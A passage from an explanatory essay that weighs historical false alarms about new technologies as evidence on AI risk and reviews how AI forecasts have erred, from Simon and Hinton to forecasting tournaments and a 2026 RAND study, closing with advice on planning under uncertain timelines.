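A cruder argument from history is that people once feared coffee, novels, or trains, and nothing terrible happened, so people who fear AI are probably wrong too. Alexander answered it in an April 2024 post, *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument*. He pointed out that people have also feared things that did happen. One false alarm therefore can't show whether the fear of AI is a false alarm too.

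A list of false alarms would be better evidence than a single story if its compiler had also looked for warnings that came true. If 19 out of 20 comparable warnings proved false, the next warning would have a 5% chance of being right, which is low but high enough to justify the reports and audits in the table above. Hanson's argument is stronger than the coffee story because he also compares what happened to people who acted on their fears.

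It can also be hard to tell which alarms were false, because people may have prevented the disaster they were warned about. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, while others credited the repairs.

### How AI forecasts have erred

People have been wrong about AI in both directions. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods, predicted that machines would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He said hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists, but hospitals still train and employ them.

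More recent forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress.

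Expected dates have moved closer too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, compares surveys of AI researchers taken one year apart. The median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The date for automating all labour moved 48 years closer, but only to 2116. The two questions are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought them through. The wording of a question can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

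People who underestimated AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its dangers. Superforecasters did worse than experts on the mathematics question and also gave extinction a lower probability, but how quickly AI will improve is a separate question from how hard it will be to control. In its tournament, the institute found no clear relation between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-range risk.

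Faster progress also increases both the risks and the benefits at stake. Suppose that forecasters expect a powerful AI system in twenty years, preparing for its dangers takes fifteen, and the system would help doctors save a million lives a year. If it arrives in ten years, preparations will finish five years too late, which supports starting sooner or slowing down. But the earlier arrival would also save ten million more lives, and each year of delay would mean a million fewer saved. The error in the forecast does not show which consideration matters more.

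If a forecast could be badly wrong in either direction, planners have reason to prepare for early dates as well as late ones. How much they should spend depends on the likely losses from preparing too early and from preparing too late, and they can't learn either from the size of the error. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as military planners use scenarios, preparing for a war over Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on its probability. They suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or when they do more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to estimate how particular policies would change the outcome, because a 20% chance of disaster is of little use to an official unless she knows whether a proposed rule would make it 10% or 25%.
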